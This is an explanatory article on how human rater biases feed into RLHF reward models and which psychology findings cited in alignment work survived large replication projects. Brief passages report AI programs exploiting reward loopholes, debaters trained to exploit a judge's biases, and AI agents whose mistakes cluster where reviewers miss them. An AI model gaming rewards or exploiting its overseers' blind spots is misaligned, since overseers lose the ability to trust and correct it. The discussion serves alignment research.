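# Which Human Judgment Biases Assumed in Feedback-Based Training Survived Replication

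## How do human judgments train AI systems, and what counts as bias in a rater?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its output. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and receives a number, the reward, for how well each attempt went. An engineer has to write the rule that produces this number. This is easy for a board game, but nobody knows how to write such a rule for "give a helpful answer", and rules that look sound often have loopholes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions programs that piled up intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, and others that quit a game early to escape a penalty. In RLHF, the engineer instead asks people which outputs they prefer, and a second program infers the reward from their choices. Two research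 groups introduced the idea independently in 2011, and a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues is the usual reference for its modern form. Since 2022, RLHF has been best known as part of how companies train chatbots.

An AI system that learns from human judgments can also learn the mistakes in them. Researchers who try to correct for this take much of their account of human error from psychology, including anchoring, framing, loss aversion and priming. Since the early 2010s, psychologists have repeated many of the experiments behind these effects, with mixed results, so parts of that account may be wrong. How much this matters depends on where human judgments enter the training process and how the process uses them.

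### From a choice to a reward

A rater is a person who compares, scores or labels AI output. Usually, the rater reads a prompt, such as a request to explain a tax form, and picks the better of two answers the AI has written. This is called a preference comparison. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so the rater had to favor one answer. Lambert notes in the 2026 textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers then usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer won. Both answers may be wrong, and the data will show only that the rater found one less bad.

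Next, developers train a reward model on these choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how well people would like the answer. In the last step, the AI writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the AI towards higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for changing too much from its starting version. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern in 2022, the reward model learned from about 33,000 prompts and the last step used another 31,000. Recipes in 2026 use many more rounds and add other methods, but Lambert still treats this one as their foundation.

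In that last step, the reward model stands in for the raters, scoring answers that no human reads. Its single score combines helpfulness, honesty, tone and length. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of an accompanying course that it also reflects the rater's psychology and whatever the interface nudged them towards. If part of the score reflects a mistake that raters make, the AI earns reward for producing the kind of answer that triggers the mistake. Kaufmann and colleagues list this among the known worries about RLHF.

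A choice is not yet a reward, and getting from one to the other takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which a rater picks the better answer with a probability that rises with its advantage in reward. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give the standard form:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B)))

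The left side is the probability that the rater picks answer A over answer B. On the right, r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, meaning how good each one is by the rater's own underlying standard, which nobody observes directly. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number x into a probability: zero becomes one half, large positive numbers come out close to 1 and large negative ones close to 0. The rationality parameter, β, sets how consistently raters pick the better answer. Suppose A beats B by one unit of reward. With β at 5 the rater picks A about 99% of the time, with β at 1 about 73%, and with β at 0.1 a little over 52%. At zero the rater is tossing a coin. (Lambert's textbook also uses the letter β for the strength of the drift penalty, which is an unrelated number.)

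To train a reward model, developers use the formula in reverse, starting from the raters' choices and looking for the rewards that make those choices most probable. If raters pick A over B 73% of the time and β is 1, the best-fitting reward gap is one unit. The choices determine only the product of β and the gap, since doubling β and halving the gap gives the same predictions, so it is convenient to fix β at 1 for all raters. The resulting formula, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952, is the basis of most reward models.

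The formula allows only for random mistakes, which are more common when two answers are close in reward. As long as β is above zero, raters pick the better answer more than half the time. Horter and colleagues object that a fixed β treats every departure from the reward as uniform noise. No positive β can describe a group of people who mostly pick the worse answer, so fitting the formula to their choices will assign that answer the higher reward.

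### A hundred raters who err, and a hundred who lean

One hundred raters compare two answers to the same question. Answer A is short and correct, while answer B is long and contains an error. Each rater independently has a 70% chance of picking A, so about 70 of them vote for it. The chance that B gets most of the votes is roughly one in 100,000, and adding raters would make it smaller. These raters show random error, which means their mistakes have no common direction and averaging the ratings reduces the error.

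If 100 raters instead all lean towards the longer answer, strongly enough that each has a 60% chance of picking B, then B wins by about 60 to 40. A thousand such raters would split about 600 to 400, so adding raters only makes the wrong result more certain. This is systematic error, which remains after averaging because it has a shared direction.

With β set to 1, the first group's votes put A ahead by 0.85 units of reward, and the second group's put B ahead by 0.41. The second group's votes alone don't show that it was mistaken, because we would also expect 60 votes out of 100 for B if B really were slightly better. If raters favor longer answers across thousands of comparisons, the reward model will learn to reward length, and will do so in answers on every other subject. Whether real raters favor length is an empirical question, but any shared bias would affect the reward model in the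 same way.

### What a bias departs from

A cognitive bias is a tendency of human judgment to depart from some standard in a predictable direction. It need not involve prejudice. In the most famous cases, the standard is mathematical. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, a bright philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination and had joined anti-nuclear protests. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the second. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second cannot be more probable than the first, whatever Linda is like.

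Raters comparing two chatbot answers rarely have such a standard. They can check a date against the facts, but for tone or tact they have only their own preferences. Horter and colleagues assume that each rater has true preferences which a bias may obscure, and they try to recover the choice the rater would have made without it. They acknowledge a risk of paternalism, since an AI judge then overrules the rater's actual choice. A more modest test is whether a rater's judgments are consistent. A 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate describe the same treatment, so a person who accepts it under one description and refuses it under the other has made a mistake, even if we don't know which answer was right.

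All of this assumes that the rater has a preference that bias can distort. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters often have none. They cite Converse's 1964 study of public opinion, in which people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave answers with little relation to each other. Many had no opinion on either occasion and replied to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such replies non-attitudes. Other people form a preference on the spot from whatever seems relevant, and would have formed a different one in a different setting. In both cases there is no stable r(A) to estimate, but the fitting procedure still returns a number.

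Raters may also interpret the same instruction differently. When asked to pick the more "helpful" answer, one rater looks for information, another for emotional support, and another for something to act on. Each will pick the same answer next week, so repeating the question does not reveal that their criteria differ.

To see how much this matters, Ghafouri and colleagues took two existing sets of ratings and filtered out the raters whose answers were least consistent. The majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing raters who scattered randomly around the common view would hardly have shifted the results that far, so the researchers conclude that the inconsistent answers lean in a particular direction. However, they expect disagreement to be mostly random error when raters understand the criterion in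 the same way, already hold stable views and use an interface that does not push them toward an answer. They think many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer meet these conditions.

### When the rater cannot check the answer

Some AI output is too hard for a rater to judge by reading it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives the example of computer code, when human judges can't tell whether it will run by reading it. Scalable oversight means methods that help people judge AI output they could not reliably judge unaided. One such method gives the rater an AI assistant. Another is debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides and a judge picks the winner, in the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one against a capable opponent. Both methods replace a hard question with easier ones that people still have to judge, so errors in those judgments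 carry through to the final verdict.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the institute, addresses this problem for debate. It models the human judge as a function that takes a question and returns a partly random answer. Asking the same question enough times can overcome random error, but it doesn't help when the judge is consistently wrong, so the debate then has to reach its conclusion through different questions. The post proposes assuming that people are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, ε, without anyone knowing which. The debater who attacks a claim may then overwrite the judge's answers on up to that fraction of questions, so a claim survives only if the case for it doesn't depend on a few answers that could be mistaken.

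The phrase "a small fraction of questions" is a problem because skilled debaters influence which questions reach the judge. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but debaters could end up asking mostly strange questions that fall inside that 1%. A reader of the post asked how anyone could measure ε for questions with no answer key. The person who replied said that more experts and more time sometimes yield a better answer to compare with. Otherwise, one might raise ε until the method stops making progress and then lower it a little, an approach the same person called not amazing.

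*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a similar concern, that when AI agents do safety research, optimisation pressure concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. If so, the pattern of a reviewer's errors matters more to oversight than their average error rate. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) examine one possible pattern, in which evaluators favour what they already believe.

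### How much of the feedback still comes from people

By 2026 human raters supply only part of the feedback. Nobody outside the companies knows how large a part, and Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. In mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer without a rater. Elsewhere, *JudgmentBench* (2026) names two dominant forms of supervision, preference comparisons and rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring an answer. An AI judge can apply either. Lambert says that AI feedback eventually became the default. Cost is an obvious reason, since he estimates that a human preference costs from $1 to $10 or more per prompt and an AI judgment less than a cent. Yet he reports that the leading companies treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Anthropic's June 2026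 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 says the company still uses crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

Replacing people with AI judges does not remove human error because, as Horter and colleagues note, language models absorb human biases from the text and ratings they learn from. Lambert reports a rule of thumb from the early debates that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data has little noise but a lot of bias. Whether this makes rater bias a minor problem depends on what bias is measured against. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines it as any gap between the AI judge's probability of preferring an answer and the human one. By that definition, human raters have no bias, and if they all favour longer answers, an AI judge that does not would count as biased.

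## Which judgment biases does alignment research assume, and on what evidence?

Alignment researchers use biases from psychology in three ways. Some cite a bias as a reason to distrust human feedback, then propose something that barely depends on that bias. Others build a bias into a mathematical model of the rater. A few try to produce or measure a bias in people doing labeling tasks.

Errors in the psychology matter most for the mathematical models, because a model that corrects for a bias that doesn't exist will change ratings that were right. If a paper cites the bias only as motivation, only its introduction is affected. An experiment on raters produces its own evidence, so its findings can hold even if the original study was wrong.

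Alignment researchers name judgment biases most often, by far, to motivate their work. Five well-known works from 2019 to 2024 mainly do this, and none of them supports the biases it names with a multi-lab replication, in which many laboratories run the same protocol on new participants at the same time.

### Debate as an amplifier of bias

The fullest argument is in Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They worked at OpenAI and wanted psychologists to help test whether people are good enough judges for debate.

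Irving and Askell argue that if people always answered questions about their values accurately, only the machine learning could go wrong. But people have limited knowledge and reasoning ability, and they show what Irving and Askell call cognitive and ethical biases, such as favoring their own group. People also mostly answer direct questions quickly and intuitively. Irving and Askell want the AI to learn the answer a person would give after someone had pointed out the biases, supplied all the relevant knowledge and allowed unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Debate is meant to approximate it, because a judge can follow an argument without being able to invent it.

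Whether debate gets closer to that answer depends on the judge. If a judge will set a bias aside once someone exposes it, the honest debater has a strong incentive to expose it, and the verdict may be unbiased. A judge with strong confirmation bias, who welcomes evidence for an existing belief and resists evidence against it, may instead reward the debater who appeals to that belief. Training would then produce debaters skilled at exploiting the judge. Irving and Askell therefore expect debate to correct the errors of judges above some threshold of ability and magnify the errors of judges below it. They describe the threshold as an intuition, and concede that the range between these two outcomes could be very wide or that the threshold could differ between questions.

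Their references on bias are mostly classics, including Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article in *Science* on the shortcuts people use when judging under uncertainty, and the 1979 and 1992 papers on prospect theory, an account of risky choice in which losses weigh more than equal gains. The closest to a replication is a 2017 study by Erev and colleagues, who designed a family of gambles that reproduces 14 known biases. However, the argument would hold without any particular bias, because it requires only that judges have some weakness a debater can find.

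Irving and Askell also wanted experiments to settle the matter, with people as the debaters because AI systems in 2019 could not debate in ordinary language. They considered adapting a study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, randomly assigning them white- or Black-sounding names. The adapted study would test whether judges still discriminate after hearing a debate about the candidate. In an informal trial on a problem in theoretical computer science, the judge believed the dishonest debater. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed. A list of biases would not have helped to catch this failure. In the next trial, judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them picked the honest debater.

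### What the surveys list

Kaufmann and colleagues give a much longer list. It includes framing effects, in which equivalent descriptions of the same options lead to different choices, and serial position effects, in which people give too much weight to the start and end of an experience. It also includes anchoring on items seen earlier, fatigue, and choice overload, which can lead people to give up on choosing. Where raters can see one another's answers, Kaufmann and colleagues also expect them to move towards agreement.

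Kaufmann and colleagues' main sources for these biases are reviews of recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. To find out what was measured, a reader has to trace the original psychology experiments through these reviews about consumers. Kaufmann and colleagues cite no replication in this part of their survey, but they recommend designing interfaces that minimize framing effects and algorithms that allow for the order of questions. Some of the effects they list may not be errors. They cite Day and colleagues (2012), who trace order effects partly to people learning how a task works, so a rater's fiftieth comparison may differ from the first because the rater has improved.

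*Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023), a survey of feedback for text-generating systems, names only two families of bias. One is a combined "anchoring/confirmation bias", for which it cites studies of people making decisions or writing with help from an AI. The other is positivity bias. People who train robots and other learning agents with praise and criticism give far more praise than criticism, which can teach the agent to avoid its goal, presumably because reaching the goal ends the praise. This evidence is much closer to feedback-based training than a review of online shopping is. But it matters less for preference comparisons than for a thumbs-up button, because favoring one answer in a comparison means marking down the other.

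Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 141 papers and set out seven qualities of good feedback, including freedom from bias. They write that psychology has found human judgment highly susceptible to biases "such as base rates, priming, asymmetry", and that they expect these in human feedback, but they give no reference in that sentence. "Base rates" presumably means base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is when judging how likely it is. Priming is the idea that exposure to one thing changes how a person responds to the next.

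Metz and colleagues mention neither again when they go through the biases one by one. They do return to asymmetry, again describing it as an excess of praise, and cite studies of people teaching machines. They also list temporal bias, where feedback shifts with the order of items or over the course of a session. One of the two works they cite for it is about language models that prefer long answers.

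The surveys have stronger evidence when they cite studies of AI output. Kaufmann and colleagues cite Hosking and colleagues (2024) for the finding that raters favor assertive answers over factual ones, and Metz and colleagues cite the same work for the finding that raters prefer long or expert-sounding answers. Researchers found both biases by observing what raters did, rather than taking them from the classic list.

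### A checklist for executives, applied to online workers

Draws, Rieger and colleagues (2021) wrote *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* for anyone who pays online workers to label data, whether or not an AI produced the data. They took a 12-item checklist that Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony had published in 2011 for business leaders facing decisions such as whether to buy a competitor, and reworded each item for labeling tasks. They cite Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article for the premise that people show biases whenever they decide under uncertainty, and infer that a list that fits executives should fit online workers just as well.

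Some of these biases apply to labeling more clearly than others. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, appears as a concern that workers will avoid or abandon a task if they might not get paid. That could change who does the labeling, but it gives no reason to expect different labels from those who stay. Priming appears only in passing, as one way that liking an item might sway a judgment about it.

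Three of the authors then read 27 crowdsourcing papers from 2018 to 2020 and marked which biases could have affected the results. They marked anchoring in 22 papers, confirmation bias in 16 and loss aversion in 6. Only 8 of the papers discussed any such bias. Draws and colleagues point out that a mark meant the three could not rule the bias out from the description of the task. The count of 22 therefore doesn't show how many of the studies anchoring actually affected.

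They also ran their own test, asking 109 workers to label search results about zoos or social networking sites on a seven-point scale from strongly opposing to strongly supporting. Workers whose own views were more favorable gave more favorable labels (a correlation of 0.27), which the researchers interpreted as confirmation bias. Workers' first labels also correlated with the average of their later ones (0.31), which they interpreted as anchoring. They then dropped the ambiguous search results, hired workers with better records and added seven more topics. Among the 56 workers in this second round, both correlations were close to zero.

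This is weak evidence for anchoring. A worker who reads every page as supportive will give a high first label and high later ones, even if the first has no influence on the rest. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to randomize what each worker sees first and compare the later labels. Because Draws and colleagues changed both the items and the workers in the second round, we also cannot tell which change helped.

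### One word for several effects

In the best-known anchoring experiments, people consider an arbitrary number and then give an estimate that is too close to it. Alignment researchers use the term "anchoring" much more loosely. Kaufmann and colleagues use it for the influence of earlier items and of other people's choices. Fernandes and colleagues apply it to a rater who sees one text alone and fails to imagine a better one. Horter and colleagues give the example of a physician who settles on a diagnosis of asthma and discounts later signs of heart failure.

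Draws and colleagues use the term for two opposite effects. In their test, they looked for labels that moved towards the first label. In their checklist, they give an example of judgment moving away from the early items. A worker is judging whether products match the search "paella pan". If the first few products have nothing to do with kitchens, the worker may accept an ordinary saucepan that would have looked wrong among real paella pans.

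So even a perfect replication of the experiment with numbers would support some of these claims but provide little evidence about others. I expect the same problem with any bias whose name is used more widely than its method, and "priming" is an obvious candidate.

### Biases inside a model, and in the laboratory

Horter and colleagues apply research on judgment biases directly to training. Their method lowers the rationality parameter, β, for comparisons in which an AI judge flags the choice as likely biased. They cite the 1983 Linda paper for the conjunction fallacy, prospect theory for the greater weight people give to losses, and recent work on clinical decisions for anchoring. They tested the method on simulated preferences and set the rate of biased choices themselves, so their results don't use any effect size measured in humans.

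Horter and colleagues assume that true preferences lie beneath the bias. Irving and Askell had already passed on a warning against this assumption from the economist Robert Sugden, who denies that a human being is a rational agent inside an error-prone psychological shell. If Sugden is right, a bias could replicate perfectly and there might still be no hidden preference to recover.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman built a bias into a model earlier, in 2016, when they inferred people's preferences while allowing for hyperbolic discounting, an inconsistent preference for rewards that come soon. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute names no bias in its analysis of debate and assumes only that a small fraction of answers are wrong, so a failure to replicate any particular bias cannot refute the analysis.

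The rarest evidence comes from experiments that manipulate a bias in people doing labeling work. Draws and colleagues cite one by Eickhoff (2018), who found that showing workers other people's judgments of a search result could change the workers' own judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues did not manipulate any bias. They took their idea of error from survey research such as Converse's, so their work depends much less on the experiments that psychologists have since tried to repeat.

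In a few important places, the only support cited is the original studies from the 1970s and 1980s. Draws and colleagues rely on such studies for the premise that lets them apply a whole checklist to online workers, and Horter and colleagues do so for two of the biases they use to motivate changing β. These old studies may well be right, but a reader who finds only the 1974 or 1983 paper cannot tell whether later attempts to replicate it succeeded.

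### A list chosen for its track record

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch took replication into account while drafting a research agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. Many bias experiments had already failed to reproduce, so Critch picked some that had reproduced well and plainly mattered for AI risk. Critch focused on developers rather than raters, and asked why a team might wrongly believe that it could control its own system or that the system shared its goals.

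Its main candidates were:

- the illusion of control, or expecting more personal success than the odds justify
- scope insensitivity, or giving similar answers about problems of very different size
- escalation of commitment, also known as the sunk cost fallacy
- the mere-exposure effect, or coming to like what is familiar
- optimism bias, or believing that misfortune is likelier to strike other people

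Anchoring, framing, loss aversion and priming are all missing.

Critch cited a 1996 meta-analysis of 53 experiments on the illusion of control and a 1989 meta-analysis of 208 experiments on mere exposure. A meta-analysis pools the results of earlier studies, which gives much better support than a single classic paper. Unlike a multi-lab replication, however, it can only include results that researchers can find. If journals published the positive results and researchers never submitted the null ones, the pooled effect will be too large. The meta-analyses Critch cited date from 2007 or earlier, before the large replication projects began.

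The published agenda leaves this material out. A prospective coauthor had asked Critch to remove it, concerned that academic AI researchers would be too unfamiliar with cognitive science. The coauthor later withdrew from the paper, but Critch did not put the material back.

The table groups the biases into families and gives the support that each set of authors cites.

| Bias family | Who invokes it | For what | Support cited |
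|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kaufmann and colleagues; Fernandes and colleagues; Draws and colleagues; Horter and colleagues | To explain the pull of earlier items, other people's choices or a first diagnosis | Reviews of recommender systems; studies of people working with AI; experiments on online workers; clinical research |
| Framing and order | Kaufmann and colleagues | To advise on interfaces and the order of questions | Reviews of recommender systems; Day and colleagues (2012) |
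| Loss aversion and prospect theory | Irving and Askell; Draws and colleagues; Horter and colleagues | To suggest gambles for testing debate; to explain why workers quit; to justify varying β | Mainly the original prospect theory papers; for quitting, studies of online workers |
| Priming | Metz and colleagues; Draws and colleagues | To predict bias in feedback | None in the first case; a 2012 crowdsourcing study in the second |
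| Reasoning errors | Metz and colleagues (base rates); Horter and colleagues (conjunction fallacy) | To predict bias in feedback; to justify varying β | None for base rates; the 1983 Linda paper |
| Confirmation bias | Irving and Askell; Draws and colleagues | To explain how debate could go wrong; to explain labels that match workers' own views | General work on bias and persuasion; a 1998 review and experiments on online workers |
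| Excess of praise | Fernandes and colleagues; Metz and colleagues | To explain ratings that are too favorable | Studies of people teaching robots and other agents |
| Taste for long or assertive answers | Kaufmann and colleagues; Metz and colleagues | To explain high ratings for poor answers | Studies of AI output |
| Missing or unstable preferences | Ghafouri and colleagues; Kaufmann and colleagues | To question whether ratings measure a preference at all | Converse (1964); Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) |
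| Developers' misjudgment of their own systems | Critch | To explain how a team could deploy a dangerous AI by mistake | Meta-analyses, reviews and some individual studies |

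## How do large replication projects decide whether a finding survived?

Researchers can repeat an experiment with the same method and new participants (a direct replication) or test the same idea with a different procedure (a conceptual replication). Monin and Oppenheimer note in *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling* (2014) that the original authors can easily dismiss a null result from a conceptual replication by pointing to the change in procedure.

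No replication is an exact copy. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 2009 American study of political behavior that used President Obama as its stimulus. Someone repeating it today could use Obama, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on the purpose Obama served in the original experiment, and researchers can get this wrong.

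The laboratories in a multi-lab replication together recruit far more people than one could alone, and they can check whether the effect varies by site.

Some findings fail checks that use only existing data. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes two such checks. In the first, researchers repeated the original analysis on the original data for 143 papers and got at least approximately the same result for 74% of them. In the second, at least five analysts per paper reanalyzed the data from 100 papers, each choosing their own reasonable method, and 74% of their analyses led to the original conclusion.

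### How large is an effect?

Researchers usually measure effect size in these experiments with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation describes how widely individual scores spread around their average. Suppose two groups score the same chatbot answer out of 100 after reading different instructions. If their averages are 62 and 56 and the standard deviation is 10, d is 0.60.

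A value of d can be converted into the chance that a random person from the higher-scoring group scores higher than a random person from the other group. If the instructions made no difference, d is 0 and the chance is 50%. The chance is 51% when d is 0.04, 66% when d is 0.60, and 96% when d is 2.42. The Many Labs projects, described below, measured effects of all three sizes.

These percentages come from the formula Φ(d/√2), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The formula divides d by √2 because the difference between two randomly chosen people's scores varies more than one person's score does. It assumes that scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, so it is an approximation for real ratings.

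Some projects report a correlation, r, instead. It runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one measurement that a linear relationship with the other accounts for. For two groups of equal size, an r of 0.25 corresponds to a d of about 0.52, and an r of 0.10 to a d of about 0.20.

### Why published effects are often too large

Journals publish positive results more readily than null ones. This is called publication bias. A positive result usually means a statistically significant one, with a p-value below 0.05. That means that if there were no effect, a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur less than one time in twenty.

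Publication bias hides failed experiments and also inflates the effects reported by successful ones. Suppose an effect is real, with a d of 0.20, and many researchers test it with 20 people in each group. At that sample size, the observed d has to reach about 0.64 to be significant, and fewer than one experiment in ten will get there, by chance. If journals print only those experiments, the published effect will be more than three times the true one, and averaging the published papers won't correct it.

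Most results published in journals are positive. Tyner and colleagues reviewed the outcomes in 200 papers and estimated that 89.6% of 3,066 claims were significant.

Researchers can inflate effects too, by trying several analyses and reporting the one that works. Preregistration is meant to prevent this. Before collecting data, researchers file a dated record of their hypothesis and planned analysis, so that others can check what they changed. Preregistration alone may not achieve much. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related ones that were not preregistered. The researchers had expected the preregistered studies to have fewer positive results and smaller effects, but found neither. I would therefore put more weight on the fact that the large replication projects recruit many more people than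 the original experiments did and report every effect they test.

*Meta-analyses are no substitute for registered replications* (2015) argues that large preregistered replications are the only compelling remedy for publication bias, although meta-analyses remain useful. The two methods can give very different results, as they did for "imagined contact". In the original experiment, British students who imagined meeting a Muslim stranger became more willing to meet Muslims, with a d of 0.86. A later meta-analysis of more than 70 imagined-contact studies put the overall effect at 0.35, while a multi-lab replication of the original experiment found 0.13. Crisp, Miles and Husnu objected that the replication should be compared with the meta-analysis's estimate for religious groups, 0.22, which is much closer, but a reader who knew only the overall figure would still have expected nearly three times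 the effect that the replication found.

### Five projects and their results

The imagined contact replication was part of Many Labs 1, which Klein, Ratliff and colleagues describe in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014). They tested 13 effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples. Every site gave participants the same short experiments in a web browser. Most samples came from university laboratories, but one consisted of 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The team included some effects already known to be reliable, so the project's success rate is not an estimate of the replication rate for psychology as a whole.

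In *Many Labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) expanded the design to 28 effects, 125 samples and 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. They picked the effects from more than 100 nominations, favoring short, often-cited experiments. They divided the experiments into two half-hour sets, so about half the samples tested each effect. Before collecting data, they asked the original authors for materials and advice and submitted the protocols for peer review.

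SCORE, a program funded by the US defense research agency DARPA, came closer to a random sample. Tyner and colleagues started from randomly selected papers published from 2009 to 2018 across the social and behavioral sciences. They completed replications of 274 claims from 164 of these papers, usually with one replication per claim. Which replications went ahead depended on cost and the availability of suitable researchers, so the final set was no longer random.

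Two smaller projects are more relevant to raters. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) covers classic experiments in social psychology and judgment, which a team at the University of Hong Kong repeated with online participants. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) reports replications of 26 experiments from *PNAS*. Both the originals and the replications used MTurk workers, who resemble the crowd workers that AI companies hire as raters.

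| Project | Findings that replicated | Original effect | Effect in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many Labs 1 | 10 of 13 | No overall figure | No overall figure |
| Many Labs 2 | 15 of 28 | Median d of 0.60 | Median d of 0.15 |
| SCORE, by Tyner and colleagues | 49.3% of 164 papers | Median r of 0.25 | Median r of 0.10 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | 16 of 28 | No overall figure | No overall figure |
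| Holzmeister and colleagues | 14 of 26 | Mean d of 0.56 | Mean d of 0.25 |

Apart from Many Labs 1, about half of the findings replicated. That includes psychology within SCORE, where 49.0% of 58 papers replicated. Effect sizes dropped especially steeply in Many Labs 2. If we draw one person at random from each group, the person from the higher-scoring group has a 66% chance of scoring higher under the median original effect, and a 54% chance under the median replication effect.

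In the *PNAS* experiments, the 14 findings that replicated kept about 70% of their original effect size on average, while the 12 that failed kept about 3%. Treating every published effect as real but about half as large as reported would therefore be wrong for most of these findings, so we need to know which group a particular bias belongs to.

Researchers can partly predict which findings will replicate. Holzmeister and colleagues ran a market in which social scientists bet on 41 candidate experiments, then repeated the 12 rated most likely to replicate, the 12 rated least likely and two chosen at random. Ten of the top 12 replicated, as did four of the bottom 12. Because most of the experiments were chosen for their extreme ratings, the overall replication rate of 54% does not describe online experiments in general. The market did worse on the classic experiments, even though the bettors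 should have had plenty of background knowledge. It predicted that 70% would replicate, but 57% did, and it was right about only 18 of the 28. An alignment researcher who picks biases from memory will probably not do much better.

### Why the success rate depends on the criterion

Klein and colleagues report 10 successful replications in the abstract of the Many Labs 1 paper and 11 in the discussion. The totals differ because of the imagined contact effect, which was significant across all participants but significant in the expected direction in only 4 of the 36 samples.

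Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria to their replications, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. Their headline figure of 49.3% uses the most common criterion, a significant effect in the original direction. The highest rate comes from testing the original and new data pooled together, which favors success because every original result was positive. The lowest comes from requiring the original effect to lie inside the replication's 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of effect sizes compatible with the new data. By that criterion, a replication can fail because its effect is larger than the original.

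A made-up case shows how the criteria can conflict. An experiment with 60 people finds a d of 0.60, and a replication with 7,000 people finds 0.15. The new effect is clearly significant, so the finding replicated by the common criterion. It failed by the strictest criterion, because the replication's confidence interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.20 and excludes 0.60. Another criterion is whether the new effect lies inside the original's confidence interval. The finding passes because that interval is wide, from about 0.08 to 1.12. If the original had used 200 people, its interval would have been about 0.32 to 0.88 and the finding would have failed. This criterion is therefore easier to pass when the original experiment was imprecise.

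Holzmeister and colleagues counted 14 to 16 of 26 experiments as replicated, depending on the criterion. Although the total barely changed, switching from statistical significance to a test of whether the original and new effects differed changed the verdict for nine experiments.

Another weakness of the common criterion is that a very large sample can make a tiny effect significant. With 7,000 people, a d of about 0.05 is enough. A finding can therefore count as replicated even when the effect is too small for anyone to notice in practice.

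A successful replication doesn't prove that the original interpretation was right. Tyner and colleagues point out that both experiments may share a flaw that produces the same misleading result. They also note that a single replication can miss a real effect by chance or because of an unnoticed difference in method. The large samples in these projects make chance an unlikely explanation for a failure, but they don't rule out a difference in method.

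### Does it matter who the participants are?

A natural explanation for a failed replication is that its participants differed from the original ones. If this were often true, we could learn little about raters from studies of students, and we would need a separate list of biases for each pool of raters.

The Many Labs projects found little support for this explanation. Klein and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in effect sizes came from the effect under study and how much from the sample. In Many Labs 1, the effect accounted for about 75% and the sample for about 0.5%. In Many Labs 2, which used far more varied samples, the figures were 78% and 0.4%. Whether people took part in a laboratory or online also made little difference. Only one effect in Many Labs 2 differed significantly between the two settings, and it was close to zero overall.

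So if a bias appears reliably among students, we should expect it among online raters too, and an AI company is unlikely to avoid it by recruiting raters in another country. If a bias fails to appear in dozens of samples, it is hard to argue that raters have it.

However, the average participant in Many Labs 2 was 22 or 23 years old, and neither project set out to recruit specialists such as doctors or programmers, who may judge answers in their own field differently. Results can also depend on local knowledge. One experiment tested whether people associate the north of a city with wealth. The effect was sizeable in the more Western, richer and more democratic countries (d = 0.55) and absent in the others (d = 0.03), presumably because the rich live in the north of some cities and the south of others.

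These results also measure how much an experimental change shifts people's answers, not what those answers are. Two groups of raters could be equally sensitive to the wording of a question and still disagree about which chatbot answer is more polite. A company that wants its reward model to reflect many people's preferences therefore still has to consider whom it asks.

### One story in 36 laboratories

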